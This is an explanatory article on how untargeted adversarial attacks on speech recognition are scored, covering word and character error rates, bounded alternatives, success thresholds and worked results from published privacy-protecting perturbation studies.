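# Evaluation metrics for untargeted adversarial attacks on speech recognition

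## What is an untargeted attack on speech recognition?

An untargeted adversarial attack on speech recognition is a deliberate change to spoken audio that makes a machine transcribe it wrongly, without aiming for any particular wrong text. Security researchers use such attacks to find out how easily automatic transcription fails. Privacy researchers use them to stop machines from transcribing conversations without the speakers' consent. The altered audio usually has to make the machine fail while remaining understandable to a person, and much of the difficulty in scoring these attacks comes from this combination of requirements.

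### From audio to text

A speech recogniser turns speech into text. Its input is a waveform, a list of numbers that trace the sound at the microphone, commonly 16,000 per second. A single word takes up thousands of these numbers, so the first stage condenses them. An audio model described in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) cuts the sound into 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and represents each by its energy in 128 frequency bands. It then merges neighbouring windows until each vector represents 0.08 seconds of audio.

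A neural network turns those vectors into words using two kinds of evidence. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* that the audio indicates which speech sounds occurred, while patterns from the training data indicate which words are likely to follow one another. The network outputs the most probable word sequence that fits the sounds. Older systems had separate components for sounds, pronunciation and language, which current systems mostly combine. In the recogniser that Alibaba's Qwen-Audio team describes in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), an encoder processes the sound and a small adapter passes the result to a large language model, which writes the transcript. The team trained the recogniser on tens of millions of hours of speech. The best systems on a public leaderboard cited by Harrington and colleagues have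 a word error rate (roughly, the share of words they get wrong) of about 4.4%.

A perturbation is the change that an attacker makes to the audio. Here *x* is the original audio, *x′* is the altered audio and *f* is the recogniser, so *f(x)* is the recogniser's transcript of the original. Training adjusts the recogniser's parameters in small steps to make the correct transcript more probable. A standard attack instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the audio in small steps to make the correct transcript less probable. After each step, it reduces the perturbation if it exceeds a size limit.

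A very quiet perturbation can do great damage. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) kept the speech at least 27 decibels above the perturbation, or about 500 times its power, yet the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. In one example, the recogniser transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitling credit and a thank-you for watching. They attribute this to the recogniser relying more on which text is likely when the acoustic evidence weakens, so that it produces fluent sentences unrelated to the speech.

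Some attacks change the speech without adding noise to it. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) remove weak components from the signal, on the hypothesis that recognisers rely on parts of the signal that human listeners don't need. The title refers to a recogniser's transcription of "No Evil" as "Kenansville". In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter an intermediate representation of the speech and then synthesise new audio from it.

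### One wrong letter is enough

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, state the two kinds of attack compactly. Let *y* be the correct transcript. An untargeted attack succeeds when

*f(x′) ≠ y*

and a targeted attack succeeds when

*f(x′) = t*

where *t* is a wrong text that the attacker chose beforehand. Both come with a constraint, *d(x, x′) ≤ ε*: the distance between the two recordings, on some measure *d*, must stay within a limit *ε*.

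The untargeted condition is far less demanding than the targeted one. Only one string satisfies the targeted condition. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) counted a success only if the output matched the target phrase exactly, with no misspelling or extra character, so a success rate under that rule is easy to interpret. The untargeted condition accepts every string except one. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a recogniser that turns "test sentence" into "test sentense". The attack has formally succeeded, but anyone who reads the transcript still knows what the speaker said.

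Unaltered speech often meets the bare condition too. Suppose a recogniser gets 4.4% of words wrong and its errors are independent. It would transcribe a 20-word utterance perfectly with probability 0.956²⁰, or about 0.41, so about 59% of such utterances would count as successful attacks without any attack. Real errors cluster, which lowers the figure, but it would stay well above zero. Spelling conventions add more false successes. Harrington and colleagues note that a word-by-word comparison marks "going to" as an error where the human transcriber wrote "gonna". A single wrong word can also be serious, as when "I was at home" becomes "I was not at home", but the bare condition treats all these cases alike.

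Some definitions, including Carlini and Wagner's, take *y* to be the recogniser's output for the clean audio rather than what the speaker said. Because the new transcript is compared with that output, a perturbation that corrected a mistake in it would count as a successful attack.

Researchers therefore score untargeted attacks by how much error they cause. Nafez and colleagues require the word error rate to be far higher on the altered audio than on the clean audio, while others set a threshold that the error must exceed.

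The word "untargeted" refers to what counts as success, however the attacker made the audio. *DUAP* (2026), a method for disrupting voice control systems, has an untargeted goal but steers a local recogniser towards a fixed text, because this steadies the optimisation and makes the audio work better on commercial services. Jin and colleagues do much the same. The wrong transcript can also take any form. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), a defence against voice cloning, describes untargeted output as incoherent, and so more likely to arouse suspicion than a readable text chosen by the attacker. That may be true of some recognisers, but the Portuguese subtitling credit was readable.

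Several other terms recur, most of them as *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) defines them. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the recogniser's internals, including its parameters. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit audio and see the output. *Transfer* is the effect of a perturbation on a recogniser other than the one the attacker built it against. A *universal* perturbation is a single precomputed change that the attacker can apply to any utterance. An *over-the-air* attack has to work after a loudspeaker plays the sound into a room and a microphone picks it up.

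### From lesser threat to privacy tool

For years researchers treated untargeted attacks as less important than targeted ones. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote that the early attacks on neural recognisers were untargeted, but they found such attacks "less interesting to study" because the attacks often caused only spelling errors. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*, cited them for the view that untargeted attacks "are not of as much concern". Of the 13 representative attacks that Liu and colleagues tabulate, 12 are targeted.

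The ranking made sense for the threat these researchers had in mind, in which an attacker makes a voice assistant carry out a command its owner never gave. Such an attacker gains little from a gibberish transcript and needs a specific command, such as "Transfer $1000 from my account", the example Joshi and colleagues use.

Their measurements, though, show how much the ranking leaves out. They scored each attacked utterance twice, once against the speaker's real words and once against the phrase the attacker wanted. With a seven-step attack of moderate strength on an undefended recogniser, the error against the real words rose from 4.5% to 63.6%, while the error against the wanted phrase stayed above 90%. The attack failed as a targeted attack but worked fairly well as an untargeted one, which only has to make the transcript wrong.

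Untargeted attacks suit people who want to protect their privacy. In 2019, Abdullah and colleagues gave the example of a dissident whose government transcribes phone calls and searches the transcripts for keywords. The dissident needs the transcript to be useless to the government and the call to be clear to the friend at the other end, but doesn't need any particular wrong text. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) applies the idea to conversation in a room, where a loudspeaker plays a sound like a quiet air conditioner while a nearby microphone listens in. The background section of *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech* (2026) describes perturbations as a former threat that researchers have repurposed to protect speech.

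These scenarios involve a speaker, an intended listener who needs to follow the speech, and an eavesdropper who wants its content without the speaker's consent. In the version Jin and colleagues describe, the eavesdropper intercepts far more speech than people could listen to, and so depends on a recogniser. The protection works only against the recogniser, since a person who eavesdrops on an altered call hears it as clearly as the intended listener does. *IO-RAE* (2026) aims to shut out human eavesdroppers as well, by obscuring the words for everyone and restoring the audio afterwards. Chhaglani, Kandepuneni and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, distinguish protecting what someone said from protecting who said it. Garbling the transcript does not by itself hide the speaker's voice.

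Untargeted attacks still serve their older purpose of testing how robust a recogniser is. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) defends this use in its ethics statement, on the ground that a system whose failures nobody has studied only looks robust. Nafez and colleagues now make untargeted attacks central to such testing, because an attacker could use them to escape content moderation, keyword search, audit logging or compliance monitoring. They also give a logical reason to reverse the old ranking. A recogniser that returned the correct text under every permitted perturbation could never return the attacker's text, so a full guarantee against untargeted attacks would also cover targeted ones.

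In this literature, keyword search is sometimes a safeguard that attackers evade and sometimes an intrusion that dissidents evade, so papers differ in whom they call the attacker. Abdullah and colleagues call the dissident the "attacker" and the owner of the surveillance system the "defender", while Chhaglani and colleagues use "adversary" for whoever tries to recover the words. The terms "speaker" and "eavesdropper" avoid this ambiguity.

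The two purposes also require different evidence. A tester who wants to show that a recogniser is fragile needs only that recogniser and a set of utterances on which it fails. White-box access is fair here because the tester is looking for the worst case. A speaker who wants privacy has to consider every recogniser the eavesdropper might run. Jin and colleagues assume that the speaker knows nothing about the eavesdropper's recogniser and never sees its output. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems, and an eavesdropper could try several on the same recording.

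### What an evaluation has to measure

Liao and colleagues define the attacker's goal as causing a high error rate on a recogniser the attacker has no access to, while preserving the speech's perceived content and quality. An evaluation needs to measure each part of that goal, and results from Chiquier and colleagues show what goes wrong when one measurement is missing. They built their perturbation against one recogniser, DeepSpeech, and then tested the same audio on another, Wav2Vec2. They also played white noise for comparison. Amplitudes are relative to the peak of the speech.

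| Added sound | Relative amplitude | Word error rate, DeepSpeech | Word error rate, Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| White noise | 0.008 | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| White noise | 0.1 | 47.1% | 70.3% |
| Their perturbation | 0.008 | 80.2% | 28.0% |

Machine error is the obvious first measure of an attack, but it has to be reported with the size of the change to the audio. Loud white noise causes much more error in Wav2Vec2 than the purpose-built perturbation does, but the noise is more than twelve times as large. At equal size, white noise has almost no effect.

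The table does not show whether a person could still follow the conversation, and the size of the change is a poor substitute for asking listeners. Carlini and Wagner reported perturbations averaging 31 decibels below the speech and expected changes that small to be imperceptible, but Qin and colleagues found that listeners could hear them. Qin and colleagues then placed their own perturbations where louder sounds at nearby frequencies would mask them, so that a change with more energy could be harder to notice. Jin and colleagues criticize many earlier methods for leaving noise so harsh that people had trouble making out the words, even though those methods explicitly limited the perturbation.

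The kind of human judgement that matters depends on the attack's purpose. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs a change that nobody can hear. Two people talking near artificial air-conditioner noise can tolerate hearing it as long as they understand each other.

The last quantity is how well a result holds for other recognisers. The word error rate caused by Chiquier and colleagues' perturbation drops from 80.2% to 28.0% between the two right-hand columns. Nafez and colleagues got much stronger transfer, but under easier conditions, because they built their perturbations on public recognisers and tested them on versions of the same recognisers further trained on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. A transfer result therefore means little unless we know how closely the two recognisers are related. A speaker can hardly count on an eavesdropper using a recogniser closely related to the one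 used to build the perturbation, and at a word error rate of 28% the eavesdropper can still read most of the conversation.

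## What do character and word error rates count?

A word error rate of 28% does not quite mean that the recogniser misheard 28 words in every hundred. It is a number of corrections divided by the length of a text. The evaluator takes a *reference transcript*, the text that counts as correct, finds the fewest edits that separate it from the recogniser's output, and computes

*error rate = (S + D + I) / N*

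Here *S* is the number of substitutions (one unit in place of another), *D* the number of deletions (reference units missing from the output), *I* the number of insertions (extra units in the output) and *N* the number of units in the reference. The result is the word error rate (WER) if the units are words, the character error rate (CER) if they are characters, and the phoneme error rate (PER) if they are speech sounds.

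*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) gives an example in which the speaker says "please open the windows" and the recogniser outputs "open a window". The recogniser deletes "please" and substitutes "a" for "the" and "window" for "windows". That is three errors in a four-word reference, so the WER is 3/4, or 75%.

### Finding the fewest edits

Suppose someone says "pin" and the recogniser writes "spine". Two insertions, an *s* at the front and an *e* at the end, turn "pin" into "spine". Comparing the words position by position would instead give five errors, because none of the first three letters match and two letters are left over. The standard method finds the smallest number of edits by filling in a table. Each cell holds the fewest edits that turn the first letters of the reference (down the side) into the first letters of the output (along the top).

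| | (nothing) | s | p | i | n | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **p** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **i** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **n** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The top row and the left column simply count up, since only insertions can build a text from nothing and only deletions can reduce one to nothing. Every other cell takes the smallest of three numbers:

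- the cell above plus 1, for a deletion
- the cell to the left plus 1, for an insertion
- the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the two letters differ and plus 0 if they match

The letters match where row *p* meets column *p*, so the cell copies the 1 from its diagonal neighbour. That 1 counts the insertion of *s*. The letters *i* and *n* also match, so the count stays at 1 along the diagonal until the insertion of the final *e* raises it to 2. The bottom right cell gives this total of 2 edits. The reference has three letters, so the CER is 2/3, or 67%.

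The method counts every edit as one error, regardless of its effect on meaning, so omitting "not" adds as much to the total as omitting "um". Morris, Maier and Green (2004), in *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL*, defend this equal weighting as the optimal way to align two transcripts.

The choice of unit changes the error rate a great deal. In Carlini and Wagner's example, "test sentence" is misspelled as "test sentense". One of the reference's 13 characters, including the space, is wrong, so the CER is 1/13, or about 8%. One of its two words is wrong, so the WER is 50%. The sentence error rate is coarser still. It is the share of utterances with any error, which is 100% here. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) lists it among the rates that the same algorithms can produce. For altered speech, it is the share of test utterances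 for which *f(x′) ≠ y*.

### Rates above 100%

Both rates can exceed 100% because the denominator is fixed at the length of the reference, while a recogniser can insert any number of units. If the speaker says "yes" and the recogniser writes "yesterday", the output has six extra letters and the reference has three, so the CER is 200%. Each unit of the reference can be deleted or replaced only once, so a recogniser that writes nothing scores exactly 100%. Matching an output of *M* units to a reference of *N* units never takes more edits than the larger of *M* and *N*, so the rate can exceed 100% only when the output is longer than the reference.

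A higher error rate does not always mean that the transcript preserves less of the speech. The 200% transcript contains every letter of "yes", yet it has a higher error rate than the blank transcript, which contains none of them and has a rate of 100%.

Attacks can produce error rates above 100%, because recognisers under attack sometimes output words that nobody spoke. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, an attack on short clips from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, raised the WER of the median clip by 183 percentage points. The paper notes that short references mechanically inflate this figure. Five extra words add 167 points to the WER of a three-word utterance but only 25 points to that of a twenty-word one.

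Before there were adversarial attacks on neural recognisers, Morris (2003), in *An Information Theoretic Measure of Sequence Recognition Performance*, objected that WER gives insertions more and more weight as errors accumulate, though he argued that insertions and deletions do equal harm. The distortion is negligible at low error rates. But he found that WER regularly exceeded 100% in heavy noise, and that replacing it with a bounded measure could completely change how a recogniser appeared to cope with different kinds of noise.

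Two bounded measures came out of this work. Let *H* be the number of hits, the units that the recogniser got right. The *match error rate* adds the insertions to the denominator:

*match error rate = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)*

It is the share of all aligned pairs that are wrong. The other measure, *word information lost*, is

*word information lost = 1 − [H / (H + S + D)] × [H / (H + S + I)]*

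The first bracket is the share of the spoken words that appear correctly in the output, and the second is the share of the output's words that are correct. Morris derived the formula by estimating how much information the output gives about the spoken words, then dropping terms that are small when the vocabulary is large. The formula therefore suits words better than letters, though it can be calculated for both.

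| Reference | Output | Unit | Error rate | Match error rate | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pin | spine | letters | 67% | 40% | 40% |
| yes | yesterday | letters | 200% | 67% | 67% |
| please open the windows | open a window | words | 75% | 75% | 92% |
| any text | one wrong word per spoken word | words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| any text | two wrong words per spoken word | words | 200% | 100% | 100% |

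The last two rows come from an example by Morris and colleagues, which McGuire quotes. Both recognisers are useless, but only WER ranks one below the other. The difference would matter to a typist correcting the transcripts by hand, because WER measures that work, but not to someone who wants to know how much of the message arrived. How much arrived is usually the question when a speaker tries to keep a conversation private.

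A weakness of the bounded measures is that they depend on the number of hits, which can differ between alignments that both use the fewest edits. Turning "ate" into "eight" takes five character edits whether or not the alignment keeps the *t*. The CER is 5/3 either way, but the match error rate is 83% if the *t* counts as a hit and 100% if it does not.

Researchers still use WER out of custom. Morris himself conceded that a measure is of little use if other researchers cannot relate their own results to it. Attack studies still report plain WER, although a successful attack raises the error rate into the range where he found WER misleading.

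### Which text counts as correct

For speech read aloud, the reference is the text on the page, as in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that many attack studies use. For conversation, somebody has to write down what was said, and people disagree. McGuire recounts a 2017 test in which Xiong and colleagues had professionals transcribe telephone calls, with a second person checking each transcript. Scored against the official reference, the professionals had error rates of 5.9% on one set of calls and 11.3% on another. Developers also often design recognisers to leave out "um" and repeated words, and each omission counts as a deletion against a word-for-word reference.

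The reference can instead be the recogniser's own output on the unaltered speech, as in Carlini and Wagner's definition. This requires no human transcript, and it isolates the effect of the perturbation because the clean error (the error rate on unaltered speech) is zero by definition.

Counting errors against the clean output instead of what the speaker said changes the count by at most the number of errors in the clean output. This is because changing one text into another by way of a third never takes fewer edits than changing it directly. Suppose the clean output of a ten-word utterance contains two errors, and the altered audio gives a transcript five edits away from that output. The altered transcript is then between three and seven edits from what the speaker said. The choice of reference therefore hardly matters when the clean error rate is 2%, but it can matter a lot when the rate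 is 26%.

*Hearing the Unspoken* compares transcripts with two different references. Its formal definition of the attack compares the altered transcript with the clean output. But its results list an error of about 2% for clean audio, which must be measured against the text the speaker read, because comparing the clean output with itself would give zero.

Differences in spelling conventions also count as errors. If the reference reads "one season" and the recogniser outputs "1 season", the WER is 50% and the CER 30%, though the recogniser identified both words correctly. If it outputs "Yes." for "yes", the capital and the full stop give a CER of 67%, the same as "spine" for "pin". Even texts that look identical can differ, because a computer may store *é* as one character or as an *e* followed by an accent.

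Evaluators therefore usually *normalise* both texts before comparing them. For Common Voice, *Hearing the Unspoken* describes capitalising the transcripts, removing punctuation other than apostrophes and collapsing repeated spaces. These steps would not make "one" match "1". Other languages need other rules. Dialectal Arabic, for example, has no standard spelling, so *Benchmarking Evaluation Metrics for Code-Switching Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022), a study of speech that mixes languages, tries merging variant forms of certain Arabic letters. Without normalisation, some of the errors attributed to an attack may be differences in formatting.

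### Subtracting and averaging

Many studies subtract the error on clean audio from the error under attack and report the rise, often written ΔWER. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) define both the total error and the rise in *SOUNDBREAK*. They made perturbations to confuse models that process sound and video together, then tested these perturbations on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. The rise in WER ranged from 3.6 to 97.2 percentage points, depending on which part of the sound-and-video model the perturbation was meant to disrupt.

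The rise in error rate measures what the perturbation contributed, which is what a tester comparing attacks wants to know. For a speaker who wants privacy, the total error rate is the relevant measure, because any error in the eavesdropper's transcript helps, whatever its cause.

Subtracting the clean error matters even more when a study reports a ratio. Chiquier and colleagues state that their perturbation jams DeepSpeech 3.9 times as much as a rival method by WER (80.2% against 20.5%) and 6.6 times as much by CER (51.4% against 7.8%). These ratios compare total error. Subtracting DeepSpeech's clean error, 11.3% WER and 3.6% CER, from both methods' totals raises the ratios to 7.5 and 11.4.

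There are two common ways to compute a single error rate for a test set of many utterances. *Pooling* divides the total errors by the total words, so longer utterances have more weight. *Averaging by utterance* takes the mean of the utterances' error rates, so each has the same weight. If a three-word utterance and a 27-word utterance have three errors each, pooling gives 6/30, or 20%, while averaging gives the mean of 100% and 11%, or about 56%.

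The strongest attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* shows the same effect on real data. A language model predicts the coming words from the first second of an utterance, and the attack then perturbs the next three seconds. On LibriSpeech, the pooled WER was 35.6% and the mean of the per-utterance WERs was 49.6%. They differ because the fixed three-second window covers a larger share of short utterances than of long ones. The median WER was 93.3% for utterances of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones. On clean speech the two methods nearly agreed, at 2.05% and 2.16%, so a researcher who compared them only on clean speech would see no reason to report which one the results used.

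Rates above 100% distort both the average and the pooled rate. If nine of ten one-word utterances are transcribed perfectly and the other becomes ten wrong words, that utterance has a WER of 1,000%, and both the average and pooled WER are 100%. The median WER is 0%. The average match error rate is 10%, which describes the results far better.

WER also depends on which part of the utterance the evaluator scores. The 35.6% covers whole utterances, including words that the attack never touched. On a second recogniser, HuBERT, the same perturbations produced a pooled WER of 19.1% over whole utterances and a median WER of 55.6% within the disturbed three seconds. Part of that difference comes from comparing a pooled rate with a median, but much of it must come from excluding the untouched words.

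### Letters, sounds and words

CER and WER differ most when errors are small and spread out. If a recogniser gets one letter wrong in every word of an English text, the WER is 100% and the CER is under 20%. A missing space has a similar effect. Writing "everyday" for "every day" is one character edit out of nine, a CER of 11%, but it counts as one wrong word and one missing word, a WER of 100%. When the recogniser replaces whole words with unrelated ones, both rates are high. Chiquier and colleagues reported CER alongside WER because a perturbation might spoil a single letter and leave the word readable.

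The phoneme error rate (PER) compares how the texts sound, not how they are spelled. "Eight" for "ate" has a CER of 167% and a WER of 100%, but a PER of 0% because the two words sound the same. The calculation in *Benchmarking Evaluation Metrics for Code-Switching Automatic Speech Recognition* also ignores the spaces between words, so "an aim" for "a name" would have a PER of 0% too. A low PER with a high WER suggests that the recogniser got the sounds right but the words wrong, and a person reading the transcript aloud might well recover the sentence. The drawback is that someone must first convert both texts into sounds, which takes a pronunciation dictionary or a similar tool for each language.

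WER barely makes sense for languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The Chinese sentence 今天天气很好 ("the weather is good today") has six characters, so one wrong character gives a CER of 17%. A program that splits text at spaces treats the whole sentence as one word and gives a WER of 100%, the same as if every character were wrong. A program that first divides the sentence into words may find three or four, so the same mistake gives a WER of 33% or 25%. Errors in a garbled transcript may also change where the program divides it.

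Other languages pack several grammatical endings into one long word, and a slip in one ending costs the whole word. Researchers have proposed error rates over syllables and over *morphemes*, the smallest meaningful parts of words, but these need language-specific processing too. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) concludes that CER is the only alternative to WER that works as a general measure across languages. (The abbreviations collide here: MER can stand for match or morpheme error rate, and SER for sentence or syllable error rate.)

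### The case of Neural Voice Camouflage

Tests of Neural Voice Camouflage, a perturbation from Chiquier and colleagues, show how much the character and word error rates can differ on the same audio. Both recognisers tested, DeepSpeech (2014) and Wav2Vec2 (2020), are old by now, so the results are useful mainly for showing how to read the metrics.

A standard attack fits its perturbation to a finished recording, but in a live conversation the words have already been spoken by the time the calculation ends. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to generate the perturbation in advance. It uses the last two seconds of speech to produce half a second of sound, which a loudspeaker plays half a second later. Because the coming words are unknown, training favours sounds that would disrupt whatever is likely to follow. The researchers trained the network on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with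 DeepSpeech as the target recogniser. It takes 0.014 seconds to generate each piece of sound.

The perturbation depends on the speaker. When the researchers played perturbations made for one person over the speech of another, DeepSpeech's WER on LibriSpeech recordings fell from 80.2% to 35.0% and its CER from 51.4% to 19.9%. They show only a few example transcripts for real rooms.

| Recogniser | WER, clean | CER, clean | WER, altered | CER, altered |
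|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 11.3% | 3.6% | 80.2% | 51.4% |
| DeepSpeech with a language model | 9.6% | 3.2% | 87.6% | 49.0% |
| Wav2Vec2 | 3.8% | 0.8% | 28.0% | 6.4% |

In the second row, adding a language model to DeepSpeech raised the WER on altered speech by 7.4 points, although it helps a little on clean speech. DeepSpeech on its own transcribes speech letter by letter, and the language model steers those letters towards real words and likely sentences. Chiquier and colleagues looked at the transcripts and found that the language model was splitting non-existent words into two real ones.

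Suppose the speaker says "window" and the recogniser, without a language model, outputs "windoen". That is one substitution, so the WER is 100%. If the language model changes the output to "wind own", there is one substitution and one insertion, so the WER is 200%. The CER is 33% both times. The researchers write that CER followed a similar trend to WER, but in their table it falls from 51.4% to 49.0%, so the language model slightly improved the transcript at the character level. The higher WER is mostly due to the wrong letters being spread over more words, and does not show that the speaker was better protected.

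If an English word and the space after it take up about 5.5 characters, the perturbation caused about 3.5 character edits per word error on DeepSpeech, enough to destroy most words. On Wav2Vec2 it caused about 1.3, which is closer to a spelling mistake. If the 28% WER on Wav2Vec2 is made up of such errors, the perturbation would protect the speaker even less than one would expect from the WER alone.

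There is some reason to doubt the 6.4%, however. For Wav2Vec2, CER is between 21% and 23% of WER in all seven conditions tested, from clean speech to an attack that got 94.5% of words wrong. For DeepSpeech alone, the proportion climbs from about 30% to 68% as the errors get worse, as expected when a recogniser starts replacing words instead of misspelling them. Nearly the same fixed proportion as Wav2Vec2's appears for DeepSpeech with the language model under white noise, where quiet noise lowers the CER from 3.2% to 2.5% while the WER rises from 9.6% to 11.3%. Perhaps the researchers calculated some of the character rates differently from the others. The 51.4% fits the surrounding results, but the test behind the 6.4% needs repeating before anyone relies on that figure.

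## When does an attack count as successful?

Papers on untargeted attacks usually lead with a *success rate*, the share of utterances on which the attack worked. This requires a threshold for how wrong a transcript must be to count. One early threshold, a character error rate (CER) above 50%, is still in use. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) chose it in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* so that trivial misspellings such as "test sentense" would not count as successes. They wanted transcripts so wrong that nobody could deduce the original.

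### The 50% rule

In the notation used earlier, an utterance counts as a success when

*CER(f(x), f(x′)) > 0.5*

The reference is *f(x)*, the recogniser's own transcript of the unaltered speech.

Neekhara and colleagues used the 50% CER threshold to build their universal perturbation as well as to score it. The perturbation lasts about nine seconds, and they cut it or pad it with silence to fit each recording. To build it, they went through 5,000 recordings from Common Voice one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to push a recording's CER past 50%, they searched for a small addition that would, added it and trimmed the total to a size limit. They repeated this until enough recordings in a separate set passed the threshold.

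The perturbation was built against DeepSpeech and then tested on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different kind of network. The level in the table compares the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the speech.

| Level | Success, DeepSpeech | Mean CER, DeepSpeech | Success, WaveNet | Mean CER, WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −42 dB | 56.13% | 64% | not reported | not reported |
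| −38 dB | 72.49% | 82% | 26.97% | 37% |
| −36 dB | 80.47% | 95% | 31.18% | 40% |
| −32 dB | 89.06% | 111% | 42.05% | 47% |
| −30 dB | 88.24% | 107% | 63.28% | 60% |

The paper's main result is a success rate of 89.06% at about −32 dB, meaning the perturbation's peak amplitude is roughly a fortieth of the speech's. The paper compares this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The mean CER was 111%, so at least some transcripts were longer than the originals. On WaveNet, the same perturbation had a mean CER of 47%, below the success threshold, but the attack still counted as successful on 42% of utterances.

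Neekhara and colleagues did not test whether readers could reconstruct the original from transcripts on either side of the 50% threshold, so the figure is a guess about when that becomes impossible. Counterexamples are easy to find. Transcribing "ate" as "eight" is well over the threshold and counts as a success, though a reader can recover the word. For the sentence "I decided it is going to be William", Jin and colleagues print the transcript "no I have it is going to be all you". The two differ by at most 15 edits in 35 characters, a CER of at most 43%. The attack therefore counts as a failure, even though the transcript omits the name, which was the whole point of the sentence.

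### AudioShield

Jin and colleagues used that transcript to illustrate AudioShield, their system for protecting calls from automatic surveillance. They kept the 50% threshold but measured the CER against what the speaker actually said.

AudioShield alters speech using an *autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses speech into a short code and a decoder turns the code back into speech. The perturbation is a fixed change to the code, so the decoder produces a new voice recording instead of adding noise to the original. The researchers trained the perturbation on 500 short LibriSpeech clips, using the recogniser DeepSpeech2. The training pushed the transcript towards a fixed phrase such as "open the door", and the perturbation towards the code of a synthetic voice speaking that phrase. Without this second objective, the success rate on two commercial services was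 only about 55%. In live use, the system delays speech by about 0.4 seconds.

The main test used 2,000 clips of one to five seconds from VCTK, a collection of read English sentences. The recognisers were four commercial services (Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba), two built on large language models (Qwen-Audio and MooER), and Whisper. On unaltered clips, the commercial services had CERs between 3% and 4%. The comparison included three universal perturbations that add sound to the recording: AdvDDoS, one made with Neekhara and colleagues' method, and one made with Zong and colleagues' method. For each recogniser, the table compares AudioShield with the rival that caused the highest mean CER.

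| Recogniser | AudioShield, success | AudioShield, mean CER | Rival | Rival, success | Rival, mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 90.55% | 80.94% | Zong | 62.67% | 57.79% |
| Amazon | 77.75% | 69.65% | Zong | 50.31% | 49.73% |
| iFlytek | 80.10% | 66.80% | Neekhara | 74.60% | 86.26% |
| Alibaba | 81.05% | 68.59% | Neekhara | 58.17% | 77.56% |
| Qwen-Audio | 77.22% | 70.43% | Zong | 70.38% | 79.25% |
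| MooER | 79.99% | 64.63% | Zong | 63.64% | 54.27% |
| Whisper | 85.43% | 71.48% | Zong | 66.48% | 60.37% |

AudioShield had the highest success rate on all seven recognisers. It remained effective on clips of eight to ten seconds, with success rates between 77% and 90% on the commercial services. Listeners also preferred its audio to that of the other methods, and simple filtering did little to restore the transcripts.

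AudioShield's lead over AdvDDoS depends partly on the phrase used in training. These results are for "open the door", which Jin and colleagues selected from ten phrases because AudioShield did well with it on both success and audio quality. On iFlytek, AdvDDoS did worse with this phrase than with any of the others, scoring 39.85% against AudioShield's 80.10%. Averaged over all ten phrases, AdvDDoS scored 60.75% and AudioShield 70.60%, which reduces the lead from about 40 points to about 10.

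### When the average and the success rate disagree

In three rows of the table, the competing method has a higher mean CER than AudioShield but a lower success rate. On iFlytek, the perturbation made with Neekhara and colleagues' method had a mean CER of 86.26%, compared with 66.80% for AudioShield, but it succeeded less often (74.60% against 80.10%).

Suppose a researcher tries two attacks on the same ten utterances. Attack A gives five of them a CER of 180% and the other five a CER of 10%. Attack B gives all ten a CER of 60%.

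| | Mean CER | Success at 50% | Success at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Attack B | 60% | 100% | 0% |

Attack A ranks higher on the mean because its successes are extreme. Attack B ranks higher at a threshold of 50%, where all its attempts succeed, but lower at 70%, where none do. The transcripts are the same in the last two columns, so the change in ranking comes only from the threshold.

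The published iFlytek figures suggest a milder version of the same pattern. With Neekhara and colleagues' method, 25.4% of the clips failed, so each had a CER between 0% and 50%. For the overall mean to reach 86.26%, the successful clips must have averaged between 99% and 116%. The same calculation for AudioShield gives 71% to 83%. AudioShield's successes are therefore closer to the threshold on average, and a stricter rule would probably turn more of them into failures. Jin and colleagues report success only at 50%, so it is unclear whether a stricter rule would reverse the ranking.

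The value of the extra error in Attack A's transcripts depends on the user's goal. A speaker trying to avoid transcription gains little when an already useless transcript gets worse, but loses a lot when half the utterances are transcribed almost correctly. For that speaker, the success rate is more relevant than the mean error, provided the success threshold is sensible.

### Success at every threshold

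*Hearing the Unspoken* avoids choosing a single threshold by plotting, for every value of *τ*, the share of utterances whose word error rate (WER) rises by at least *τ* over the clean error. The curve starts high, because small rises are common, and falls as *τ* grows.

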